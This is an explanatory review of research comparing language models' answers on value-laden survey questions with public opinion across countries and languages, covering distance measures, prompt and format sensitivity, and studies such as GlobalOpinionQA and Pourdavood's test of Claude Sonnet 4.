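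This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 9, a model that always answers 10 and a model that always answers 1 both have a distance of 1. That is acceptable when the options have no natural order, which is why *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) uses it for a mixed set of Pew and World Values Survey questions.

For ordered scales, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing this by the longest possible move, 9 steps on a ten-point scale, gives a value from 0 to 1. The model that always answers 10 is then 0.11 from the country, while the one that always answers 1 is 0.89 away.

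### Why averages mislead most on controversial statements

Suppose half of a country's respondents answer 1 and half answer 10, while a model answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half. Both averages are 5.5, so comparing averages would show a perfect match, although no respondent gave either of the model's answers. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. The table adds two other models for comparison.

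| Model's answers | Distance between averages | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6, equally often | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Always 1 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 10, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always answers 1 has a smaller Jensen–Shannon distance from the country than the model that answers 5 or 6, because half the country also answers 1. But its Wasserstein distance is slightly larger, because the other half's answers would have to move the full length of the scale.

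Averages become more misleading as controversy grows. For any fixed rating:

average squared distance from respondents = (rating − country average)² + variance of the country's answers

Comparing a model's rating with a country's average leaves out the variance in people's answers. If everyone answers either 1 or 10, the variance equals 20.25 × contention. It is largest when respondents split evenly, and a rating that matches the average is then still 4.5 points from every answer.

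An average leaves much less room for error when most people in a country answer near one end of the scale. Jordan's average on homosexuality was 1.3, and 1 is the lowest possible answer, so a model with the same average must answer 1 at least 70% of the time.

Fine-tuned models often concentrate on one answer, so they rarely match a divided country's distribution. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose that answer. But it isn't obvious that a model should match a divided public. The model in the table that answers 1 or 10 equally often has a distance of 0, yet it would give each user an extreme rating at random.

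A model can also match a country question by question and still combine its answers in ways that people do not. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated, then compared these patterns. The distance between national publics was 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between models and people was 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral came closest to Americans on the averages, but its pattern was 1.62 away from theirs because its answers were too rigidly correlated.

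### When the format changes the answer

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, most of them from 2023, on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts that forced the model to choose. Without such an instruction, four of the ten models never picked an option, and the model that did so most often picked one 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 63% argued both sides and 6% refused outright. The researchers then applied increasing pressure, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die, but the GPT-4 models still rarely picked an option.

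Röttger and colleagues also varied the prompt wording for two of the models. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Over ten paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. When the two models had to write free text instead of picking an option, their majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on about one proposition in three, and never from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that multiple choice makes models more likely to agree, or that free text makes them more likely to disagree, but the experiment can't show which.

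Newer models had similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with the option's text instead of its number. The effect of these trivial changes was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers could therefore mistake the effect of an answer format for a cultural leaning.

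Leaving out a neutral option can also produce a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others, based on forced choices between pairs of outcomes. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced ranking therefore poorly describes the model's default answer, though it might still matter in a decision that has no neutral option. Khan and colleagues conclude that narrow tests cannot support broad claims, not that such tests are fundamentally invalid.

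The task surrounding a question can affect a model's answer more than the question's wording does. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has more beautiful people and which is more democratic. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. Changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37% of tests. For the one model that went through every check, changing the context also altered the choices in 37% of tests, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%.

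When the prompt gave no task, all five models leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North than they did on average across contexts, so that prompt is not a neutral baseline. Most survey-based research uses prompts of this kind, although ratings of single statements may be less sensitive to context than choices between countries. The models' broad priorities were similar across contexts. When they ranked 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented and sums of money, the average correlation between rankings from different contexts was 0.96. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

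### Averaging over wordings, and larger models

One reply to these criticisms is that researchers can measure the variation and average over it. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, split it into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' averages

Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 when the prompt stays the same, while the averages for different prompts have a standard deviation of 2. Averaging a hundred runs of one prompt still leaves a typical error of about 2 points, because repeating a prompt doesn't reduce the variance between prompts. Running a hundred different prompts once each reduces the error to about 0.2.

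Debevc and colleagues applied this idea to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, sampling 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other settings. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but instruction phrasing, language and answer format all significantly affected their positions. The researchers warn that a position near the centre may not mean moderation, because random answers also average out to the centre. Similarly, a model that picked numbers at random on the 1 to 10 scale would average 5.5 and could look moderate.

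Another reply is that larger models are more consistent. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tested six older models on 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries. They paraphrased and negated the statements, swapped the order of the answer labels and ran each prompt 30 times. Across paraphrases, the largest Llama 2 model was about as consistent as six student volunteers, scoring 0.89 to their 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models were less consistent than the students on negated statements, where a perfectly consistent respondent would score close to −1 because someone who supports a statement should reject its negation. The students scored −0.69, and no model scored below −0.36.

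*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) also found that models were relatively consistent across paraphrases, formats and translations, though less so on controversial topics. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), rewording a prompt sometimes reversed smaller models' votes on parliamentary motions. Larger models' votes were highly stable, and the overall political pattern held.

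A model that gives stable ratings when a question is reworded can still change them when the context changes. In experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model was the least. A capable model may ignore a trivial change of wording but respond to a change of task, so a test that only paraphrases the question would make it look more consistent than it is.

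A stable score may also fail to predict what a model does elsewhere. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced-choice questionnaires as a consistent way to compare models, citing evidence that different questionnaires give results in the same direction. But in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that leading models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss voting-guide questionnaire. When eight of them faced more concrete choices, voting yes or no on 48 real referendums after reading official summaries, most agreed more with centrist parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

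A model's decisions in concrete situations may also be less sensitive to prompt wording than its questionnaire answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about personal values varied by 9.3% of their average across five versions of the prompt, while decisions in described situations varied by 2.5%.

### Translation and the human use of scales

Translation may change a question's meaning. If "justifiable" were translated as a word closer to "excusable", a model's rating might rise, and a researcher could mistake the increase for cultural influence. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions and native speakers check the translations. Libovický started from machine translations into German and Czech, which native speakers corrected against the official World Values Survey versions. Barmettler largely avoided the problem because the Swiss government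 publishes its referendum texts in four languages.

Official survey wording brings the model's question closer to the one people answered, but that wording may have been in the model's training data. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from a survey website, although its scores and ranking of countries differed from the published results.

People in different countries also use rating scales differently, which affects the human baseline. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale while Americans readily gave high scores. Suppose people in two countries approve of divorce equally, but those in the first avoid the ends of the scale, so the averages are 7 and 9. A model that answers 9 would seem to share the second country's values when it may only use the scale in the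 same way. Comparing full distributions would not solve this, because the Jensen–Shannon distance also treats 7 and 9 as different answers. Reducing the scale to approval and disapproval would help, but would discard information about how strongly people feel.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* repeats a broader warning from Alemán and Woods (2016) about value scales that combine several World Values Survey questions. Scores on these scales are comparable across countries only if the same questions belong together in every country and reflect the underlying value equally strongly. Alemán and Woods argue that these conditions are not met outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The warning applies less directly to a single question such as the one on homosexuality, where the averages for Jordan and Germany are 6.6 points apart. Differences in how people use the answer scale are unlikely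 to explain a gap that large, but they could easily explain a gap of half a point.

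## Whose opinions do the ratings resemble when no country is named?

When a prompt asks a survey question without naming a country, fine-tuned models usually give answers closer to public opinion in the United States or Northern Europe than in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2023, using different surveys and measures of similarity, but they disagree about which country's opinions the answers match best. The models may also resemble a kind of person, such as a well-educated liberal, who is more common in some countries than others.

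### GlobalOpinionQA and the early results

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues published GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers people gave in different countries. They took 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one Anthropic model and compared its answer distributions with each country's. On average, the model's answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America.

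Even the most similar country's opinions can differ considerably from the model's. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3% and "morally unacceptable" 0.8%. About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable".

Most of the questions have answers from only a few countries, so the countries' scores depend on different sets of questions. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) avoided this problem by using only questions answered in all seven countries it compared, one from each of seven world regions. It tested nine openly available models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, all nine models' answers were closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans', and afterwards they were closer to Americans'. So the similarity to American opinion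 that Durmus and colleagues found in an assistant may not extend to base models.

### Sixty-six countries and the world average

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) put 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and compared the answers with those from 66 countries and territories. They gave each model five worked examples and had it write out a percentage for each answer option, such as 31% for the first and 4% for the second, rather than a single rating. The similarity score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, so 1 means the two are identical.

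DeepSeek-R1's similarity score was 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. On a ten-point scale, its answers would have to move by an average of 0.9 points to match the Americans' and 1.9 points to match the Egyptians'. Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada came next after Chile, an unexpected mix if the model's views are Western.

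The world average helps explain this ranking. Liu and colleagues averaged the answer distributions of all the countries, then measured how similar each country was to that average. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were more similar to the world average than to DeepSeek-R1. People there answer much as the world does overall, so any model with fairly typical answers will resemble them. The United States was about equally similar to both, so it came first partly because American answers are close to the world average. Some developed countries were more similar to the model than to the average, but most countries, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, were less similar.

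One weakness of this method is that a model writing out percentages may be predicting survey results instead of rating the statements. The ranking could show which publics DeepSeek-R1 treats as typical, and a user who simply asked for a rating might get something else. The results were at least stable when Liu and colleagues shuffled the options or changed the worked examples, with each model's scores across countries correlating at about 0.97 or higher with the original ones.

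Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with older surveys, using 75 questions that appeared in all three of the latest waves. Both models were closer to the answers from 2017 to 2022 than to those from 2010 to 2014 or 2005 to 2009. This comparison covered only countries that the models matched about as well as the world average did, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of Egypt or Myanmar.

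### Chinese models are not closer to China

China was among the six countries least similar to DeepSeek-R1. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) found a similar mismatch with a different survey, which has 24 questions and is based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who studied how cultures differ. The answers produce six scores, which measure things like acceptance of unequal power and the importance of the individual. Eight models each answered the survey 50 times, and Luther and Brown added up the differences between each model's six scores and those of six countries.

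When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models gave ratings closest to those of the United States. Their total differences from it ranged from 52 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 114 for Claude Opus 4. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. The two DeepSeek models were furthest from China, differing from it by an average of more than 40 points on each score.

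This is weaker evidence for an American bias than it looks. The other countries were China, France, India, Iran and Japan, so a model that answered like Germans or Canadians could easily have appeared American. Many of the questions were about bosses, job security and free time, and a model that resembles Iranians on those may rate divorce or homosexuality quite differently from them. The scoring also magnifies small differences. A one-point change in the average answer to a single question changes the score that depends on it by 25 to 40 points, a large part of DeepSeek-V3.1's total of 52.

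*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used questions closer to the disputed statements, taken from a moral judgement questionnaire and the World Values Survey. It too found that Chinese models keep what it calls a "liberal, American perspective", for example on homosexuality and corporal punishment. But many Americans are not liberal on these subjects, so whether a model's answers are liberal and whether they resemble Americans' answers need to be tested separately.

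### Claude Sonnet 4 and 90 countries

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on 55 World Values Survey items about moral questions, gender and family, religion, tolerance of neighbours, political authority and the economy. Pourdavood presented each item five times and instructed the model to choose the option that best represented its view. Three items produced no usable answer.

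Across the other 52, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th of 89 countries, with 0.77. Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) came last. Tao and colleagues, whose earlier research Pourdavood summarises, also found that GPT models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

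The order near the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for Germany (0.77 to 0.92) and the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlap considerably. Libya's interval ends at 0.52, well below both. The items' scales also range from two options to eleven. Unless the answers are rescaled, longer scales produce higher numbers for everybody, which raises all the correlations. Pourdavood mentions standardising the answers for other analyses but not for this one. The differences in scale length probably affect the ranking less than the correlations themselves, because a comparison of whole answer distributions put the countries in nearly the same order.

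Pourdavood prioritized items on which national averages differ most. This is a sensible way to tell countries apart, because Claude's answer to a question on which countries agree, such as the importance of family, would show little about which country it resembles. However, the correlations cover only divisive subjects, and Claude may well be closer to Libyans on other subjects.

Pourdavood also placed Claude on a map of world cultures by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance and personal freedom. Claude scored 0.44 on the first axis, about the same as Germany, and 1.88 on the second, higher than any country but almost level with Denmark at 1.87. Its nearest neighbours on the map were Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway,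 Iceland and Germany.

### Does Claude go beyond every country?

On 31 of the 47 items that Claude answered at least twice, its answer lay outside the range of all 90 national averages. Pourdavood describes these as "positions that no human population holds", but that doesn't follow, because the test compares Claude's repeated answer with national averages, and people within a country can hold views far from its average.

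A country can average 10 on a ten-point scale only if everyone in it answers 10. The highest national average for homosexuality was 9.02, so Claude's rating of 10 is above every country's average. But more than half of the German respondents in the World Values Survey also answered 10, which puts them above every country's average too.

For some items, the averages alone show how common Claude's answer is. On whether men make better political leaders, Claude chose 4, the strongest disagreement, and the highest national average was 3.69. If a share *s* of people in that country chose 4, everyone else chose 3 at most, so:

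average ≤ 4 × *s* + 3 × (1 − *s*) = 3 + *s*

The average was 3.69, so *s* must be at least 0.69, which means at least 69% of people in that country gave the same answer as Claude. The table uses this reasoning for the last four items and counts of individual answers for the first three.

| Item and scale | Claude's answer | Closest national average | People who gave Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
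| Homosexuality (1–10) | 10 | 9.02 | 55.4% in Germany |
| Sex before marriage (1–10) | 10 | 8.83 | 57.2% in the Netherlands |
| Death penalty (1–10) | 1 | 1.67 | 37.1% in the Netherlands |
| Parents beating children (1–10) | 1 | 1.23 | At least 77% in the closest country |
| Women's equal rights (1–11) | 11 | 10.74 | At least 74% in the closest country |
| Men as better leaders (1–4) | 4 | 3.69 | At least 69% in the closest country |
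| Drug addicts as neighbours (1–2) | 2 | 1.64 | 64% in the closest country |

The German and Dutch figures are unweighted, and the World Values Survey counts behind them include people who gave no answer. In each of the first three rows, Claude's answer was the most common one in the country shown. In the other four, it was the majority answer in at least one country. The problem is clearest in the last row, where there are only two options, so any consistent answer is more one-sided than the responses from any country that isn't unanimous.

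The national averages are less conclusive on other items. Claude rated income equality 2, while the lowest national average was 4.37, and rated a military takeover 1, while the lowest national average was 2.87. Many people could have answered 1 or 2 even where the average is near the middle, so the individual answers should be checked as well.

Claude rated prostitution and casual sex at 5 and suicide at 3, and its ratings of divorce varied between 7 and 10. The paper's own figures therefore contradict its statement that Claude chose an extreme position on every moral item.

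Selecting divisive items probably didn't create the result by itself, because where countries differ widely, their averages cover more of the scale and leave less room for ratings outside that range. But since the 47 items were selected, the 31 can't be taken to represent two thirds of all values.

A weaker version of the claim, that few people combine all of Claude's answers, could be true. In the Netherlands, for example, the share who gave both sex before marriage a 10 and the death penalty a 1 could be anywhere from 0% to 37.1%. Pourdavood didn't count such people, although the survey's individual records would allow it. Claude's answers also vary much less than a population's, since it gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 items. Those repetitions can't show how much its answers depend on the wording or the order of the options.

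### Advice, country cues and the survey instruction

Pourdavood also rewrote each item as a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after their 19-year-old son says he is gay. A second copy of Claude read the replies and estimated where the advice would fall on the original survey scale. A human coder checked 40 of these estimates and differed from them by 0.175 points on average.

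Pourdavood then began each request with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of twelve countries, including Sweden, Japan, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt. The estimated position changed in only 138 of 545 comparisons with the original advice, and 83 of those changes were towards opinion in the named country. The average effect was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country had a statistically significant overall effect.

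In 61% of replies, Claude described several views but leaned towards one. It gave a clear recommendation in 30% and left the matter to the user's culture or values in 3.5%. It gave clear recommendations in 80% of replies about gender and family, but in only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

The cue was weak, and the user was asking for help, not for their country's typical view. A survey scale also doesn't measure everything that makes advice suitable. If Claude told parents in both Sweden and Nigeria to support their son, but warned only the Nigerian parents about the law, both replies would get the same score.

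Pourdavood tested whether the survey instruction had produced Claude's views by sending the questions without it. Refusals rose from 14.9% of replies to 44.4%. On the 33 items that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the ratings correlated at 0.98, and the largest change was for prostitution, from 5 to 7. So the instruction made Claude much more willing to answer but barely changed its answers. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar ratings, with a correlation of 0.96. Both models come from Anthropic, so their agreement does not show that other companies' models share the profile.

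### Country, education, religion and age

National averages can't show whether a model resembles Swedes in general or the sort of person who is common in Sweden. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* therefore compares ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4, with individuals. It uses the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions in 2023 and 2024 about personal values, trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights.

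Each person receives a similarity score for each model. For one question:

score = 1 − (difference between the two answers / number of options)

The person's overall score is the average over all the questions that every model answered. The table shows how far apart some groups were, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups compared | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden (highest) and Bulgaria (lowest) | 0.090 |
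| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Country produced a larger gap than any single social factor, but the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is equivalent to less than half a point on a five-point question.

Models were closer to people with more education, with a noticeable jump from a master's degree to a doctorate. They were also closer to non-religious people than to religious people. Age had no consistent effect, because some models were closer to the young and others to the old. Models were closer to people on farms or in the countryside than to those in big cities, suburbs or towns, which doesn't fit the stereotype of a liberal city-dweller.

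Education, income, religion and the other characteristics that the survey recorded explain only a small part of the differences between countries. Swedes, for example, might score highly because more of them are educated or non-religious, so the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to give all the countries roughly the same mix of these characteristics. The differences between countries shrank by no more than about 15% for any model, and by about 3% for GPT-5.5. Something about living in Sweden or Bulgaria therefore matters beyond the recorded characteristics.

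The researchers also tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model. The 15 social factors together explained about as much as country or somewhat less. Country and the social factors combined explained 28% to 43%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. Two people of the same country, age, education and religion can differ a great deal in how closely a model matches them.

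Country mattered much less for most models when the researchers used only 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as the importance of being creative or loyal to friends. This may be because people in different countries share many general values but disagree about specific issues such as adoption by gay couples. The more a survey asks about those issues, the more nationality will seem to determine whom a model resembles.

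The study compared people by how interested they were in politics and found that models were closer to those with more interest. It did not group people by left or right. The survey asks people to place themselves on that scale, but at least one model refused to do so every time, so the main analysis left the question out.

The scores also partly reflect how models use the scale. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, but it often chose the middle option, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, gave many extreme answers in Pourdavood's test. The two studies suggest that extreme answers are not a fixed feature of Claude models, but they can't show that Anthropic's models have become more moderate, because their questions and instructions were different.

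### American, Western, Northern European or liberal?

The models' ratings resemble American opinion poorly on statements that divide Americans. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the death penalty a 1. In the World Values Survey, only 13.4% of American respondents gave it a 1, while 11.7% gave it a 10, and the most common answer was 5. The most common Dutch answer was 1. According to King's College London, 81% of people in Sweden call homosexuality justifiable, compared with 67% in Germany and 44% in the United States. The most common American answer on homosexuality in the World Values Survey was 10, but about half as many Americans gave it a 1. The two studies that ranked the United States first don't outweigh this evidence, because one included no Northern European country and the other found that American answers are close to the world average.

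"Western" is a better label but too broad, because Bulgaria and Sweden, both members of the European Union, were at opposite ends of the European comparison. Many researchers use the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Taiwan is all of these except Western, but only 7.7% of its respondents in the World Values Survey gave homosexuality a 10, and 28.9% gave it a 1. Wealth, education and democracy are evidently not enough to produce the answers Claude gave.

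Two quite different studies support the label "Northern European". Pourdavood found Claude Sonnet 4 closest to Germany and the Netherlands, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* found ten other models closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe. However, the European study could not have ranked the United States or New Zealand, and New Zealand was third in Pourdavood's ranking. Many people elsewhere also give the same answers, which the label obscures.

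The remaining possibility is that models resemble educated liberals in every country. In Europe, models do resemble more educated people more closely, but education does not explain the differences between countries. Evidence about politics comes from narrower studies. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found in 2023 that models disproportionately reflected liberal, college-educated Americans. In Barmettler's Swiss tests, models leaned left, but less so when they voted on actual referendums. No comparable test has distinguished left-wing from right-wing opinions across dozens of countries.

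On disputed social questions, "socially liberal" describes the ratings best, and they are closest to majority opinion in Northern Europe. The evidence for this is strongest for Anthropic's models and for subjects such as homosexuality, gender equality and punishment. On abstract personal values or life at work, nationality is a much less reliable guide to whose opinions a model's ratings resemble.

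## Does the rating change with the language of the question or the country named?

Both the language of the question and the country named can change a model's rating, but naming a country moves it towards local opinion more reliably than translating the question does. A country cue is an explicit mention of the user's country, or of the country whose view the user wants. If users don't say where they live, the model has only the prompt language, which is the weaker signal.

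Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that older models such as Llama 2 expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could answer the same question differently in another. Later research has tried to measure this effect and find out whether it has anything to do with culture.

### How far does neutral writing move?

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, gender, immigration and public transport. The models wrote almost 74,000 passages instead of giving ratings. For each combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. One instruction was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies". The neutral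 instructions replaced "supporting" with a phrase such as "on the topic of".

The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Software first converted each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. A simple classifier learned from the cell's 20 one-sided passages how the texts for the position differ from the texts against it. For each neutral passage, the classifier then estimated the probability *p* that it belonged with the texts in favour:

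position = 2 × *p* − 1

A passage's position runs from −1, if it reads just like the model's case against, to +1, if it reads just like the case in favour. If *p* is 0.7, the position is 0.4. The cell's neutral point is the average position of the ten neutral passages. Amayuelas and colleagues repeated this with three embedding programs, put the results on a common scale and averaged them, so the final figures are in standard deviations and have no fixed limits.

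This method compares the model only with its own arguments in the same language, so researchers do not have to decide what counts as neutral in Thai or Greek. The drawback is that each language has its own axis. If a model argued against democracy more fiercely in Arabic than in Japanese, the same neutral text would probably look more favourable to democracy in Arabic. A shift in the neutral point can therefore come from the one-sided passages as well as from the neutral ones.

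Three people checked the results by reading passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their judgements of individual passages correlated weakly with the software's, at 0.31 to 0.37, but the averages for whole topics correlated at 0.51 to 0.77. The findings are therefore more reliable for broad patterns than for single passages.

### Five times as much of a small share

Amayuelas and colleagues split the variance in the neutral passages' positions into parts.

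| Source of variation | Share of all variance |
|---|---|
| Language, with the same effect on every topic | 1.0% |
| Language, with a different effect on each topic | 6.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or combined with language and topic | 1.4% |
| Differences between passages in the same cell | 88.0% |

The two language rows add up to 7.4%, about five times the 1.4% for the model. So switching from English to Hindi should produce a larger systematic change than switching from a French model to a Chinese one.

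But all the systematic variation makes up only 12% of the total. The other 88% is variation within cells, where the model, language and topic are the same. It comes mostly from the prompts, since each of a cell's ten neutral passages answered a different one. One prompt might request an editorial about the cost of healthcare, for example, and another a report about its quality. Random sampling is not the main cause, because the share barely changed when the researchers set the temperature to 0. If we take square roots of the variances, the typical difference within a cell is about three and a half times the typical effect of language. Comparing one reply in Hindi with one in English therefore reveals almost nothing about the effect of Hindi.

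### No language is liberal or conservative

The effect of language mostly differed by topic. On democracy, neutral texts in Arabic leaned furthest towards the case for democratic governance, at 0.71 above the average for all languages, while Japanese texts were 0.96 below it. On gender policies, Russian was highest and Hindi lowest. On immigration, French was highest and English lowest. Subtracting a fixed amount for each language would therefore not correct for the effect.

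The pattern also did not match what speakers of the languages believe. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with World Values Survey answers on the 11 topics with suitable questions, and found no statistically significant correlation after correcting for running 11 tests. With only 16 languages, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Grouping the languages by civilisation, such as Western, Islamic or Orthodox, worked no better than chance. Spanish and Russian had the most similar patterns across topics.

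The researchers expected language to matter more for value-laden topics than for technical ones. It explained 11.4% of the variance on democracy and 11.2% on gender, compared with 2.8% on renewable energy. However, the averages were 8.1% for value-laden topics and 7.1% for technical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A topic's sensitivity to language is therefore a poor sign that it is controversial.

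All 11 models shared much of the pattern. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its results from the average of the other ten, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.61. The models may have learned similar things from similar text in each language. They may also have all reacted to the same translations, because the study used only one translation per language, produced by Claude Opus 4.7. An automated check flagged 29 of the 225 translated stance words, such as those for "supporting" or "regarding", as possibly expressing the wrong stance.

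Amayuelas and colleagues partly answer this objection. Within a language, swapping one stance word for a synonym typically moved the neutral point by 0.163, whereas changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. Word choice could explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it. A second, independent set of translations would settle how much it explains.

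### Do ratings on survey questions change too?

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested whether a multilingual model expresses the same views in every language, like a polyglot, or different views in each, like a group of separate speakers. More than thirty models answered multiple-choice questions from a European values survey in eight languages. The questions were translated by humans, and the order and labelling of the options varied. Larger fine-tuned models were more consistent overall. On some questions, all the models gave the same answer in all the languages, while on others the answers split. Every consistent fine-tuned model seemed to answer differently by language, but only on certain questions.

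Answers that vary with language may still fail to match local opinion. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on the survey items about whether actions are justifiable. They used the wording and languages of the original interviews, asked each question ten times and averaged the ratings. For countries where interviews were held in several languages, they weighted each language by its share of the interviews.

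GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed noticeably between languages, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also understated the differences between Western countries and the rest of the world. On the subjects that divide countries most, such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its ratings in all languages clustered around the values typical of Western countries. Its ratings of tax cheating and bribery were almost completely negative in every language, so they varied little between countries. On political violence, by contrast, its ratings varied more between countries than people's answers did.

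Even official translations of a survey question may differ slightly in meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025) reports that the World Values Survey item on "having casual sex" refers in German to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and in Arabic to sex outside a formal marriage. A model that gave a lower rating in Arabic might be responding to the stricter definition. The official wording is therefore better suited to comparing a model with one country's respondents than to comparing its ratings across languages.

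### The same side in every language

Some evidence suggests that language hardly matters. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times in each language. On agree-or-disagree questions, the models gave much the same answers in every language, apart from some differences in refusals. For example, they strongly disagreed that men are better suited to leadership than women.

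Advice was also stable across languages on subjects where a cultural difference seemed likely. ChatGPT advised a parent who didn't "believe in" a son's being gay to listen to him with an open mind, whether the question was in English, Chinese or Arabic. Piper concluded that chatbots express liberal, secular values whatever language people use, including languages whose typical speakers don't share them.

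The more open-ended answers differed between languages. Asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first, whereas in English it began with tolerance and respect. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect in Chinese too, and Piper warns against cultural explanations for what may be random variation. DeepSeek's advice did change with the language when a user planned to join a protest that their sister considered dangerous. It helped the user reassure her in both languages, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT didn't do this in Chinese, so the cause was probably something particular to DeepSeek.

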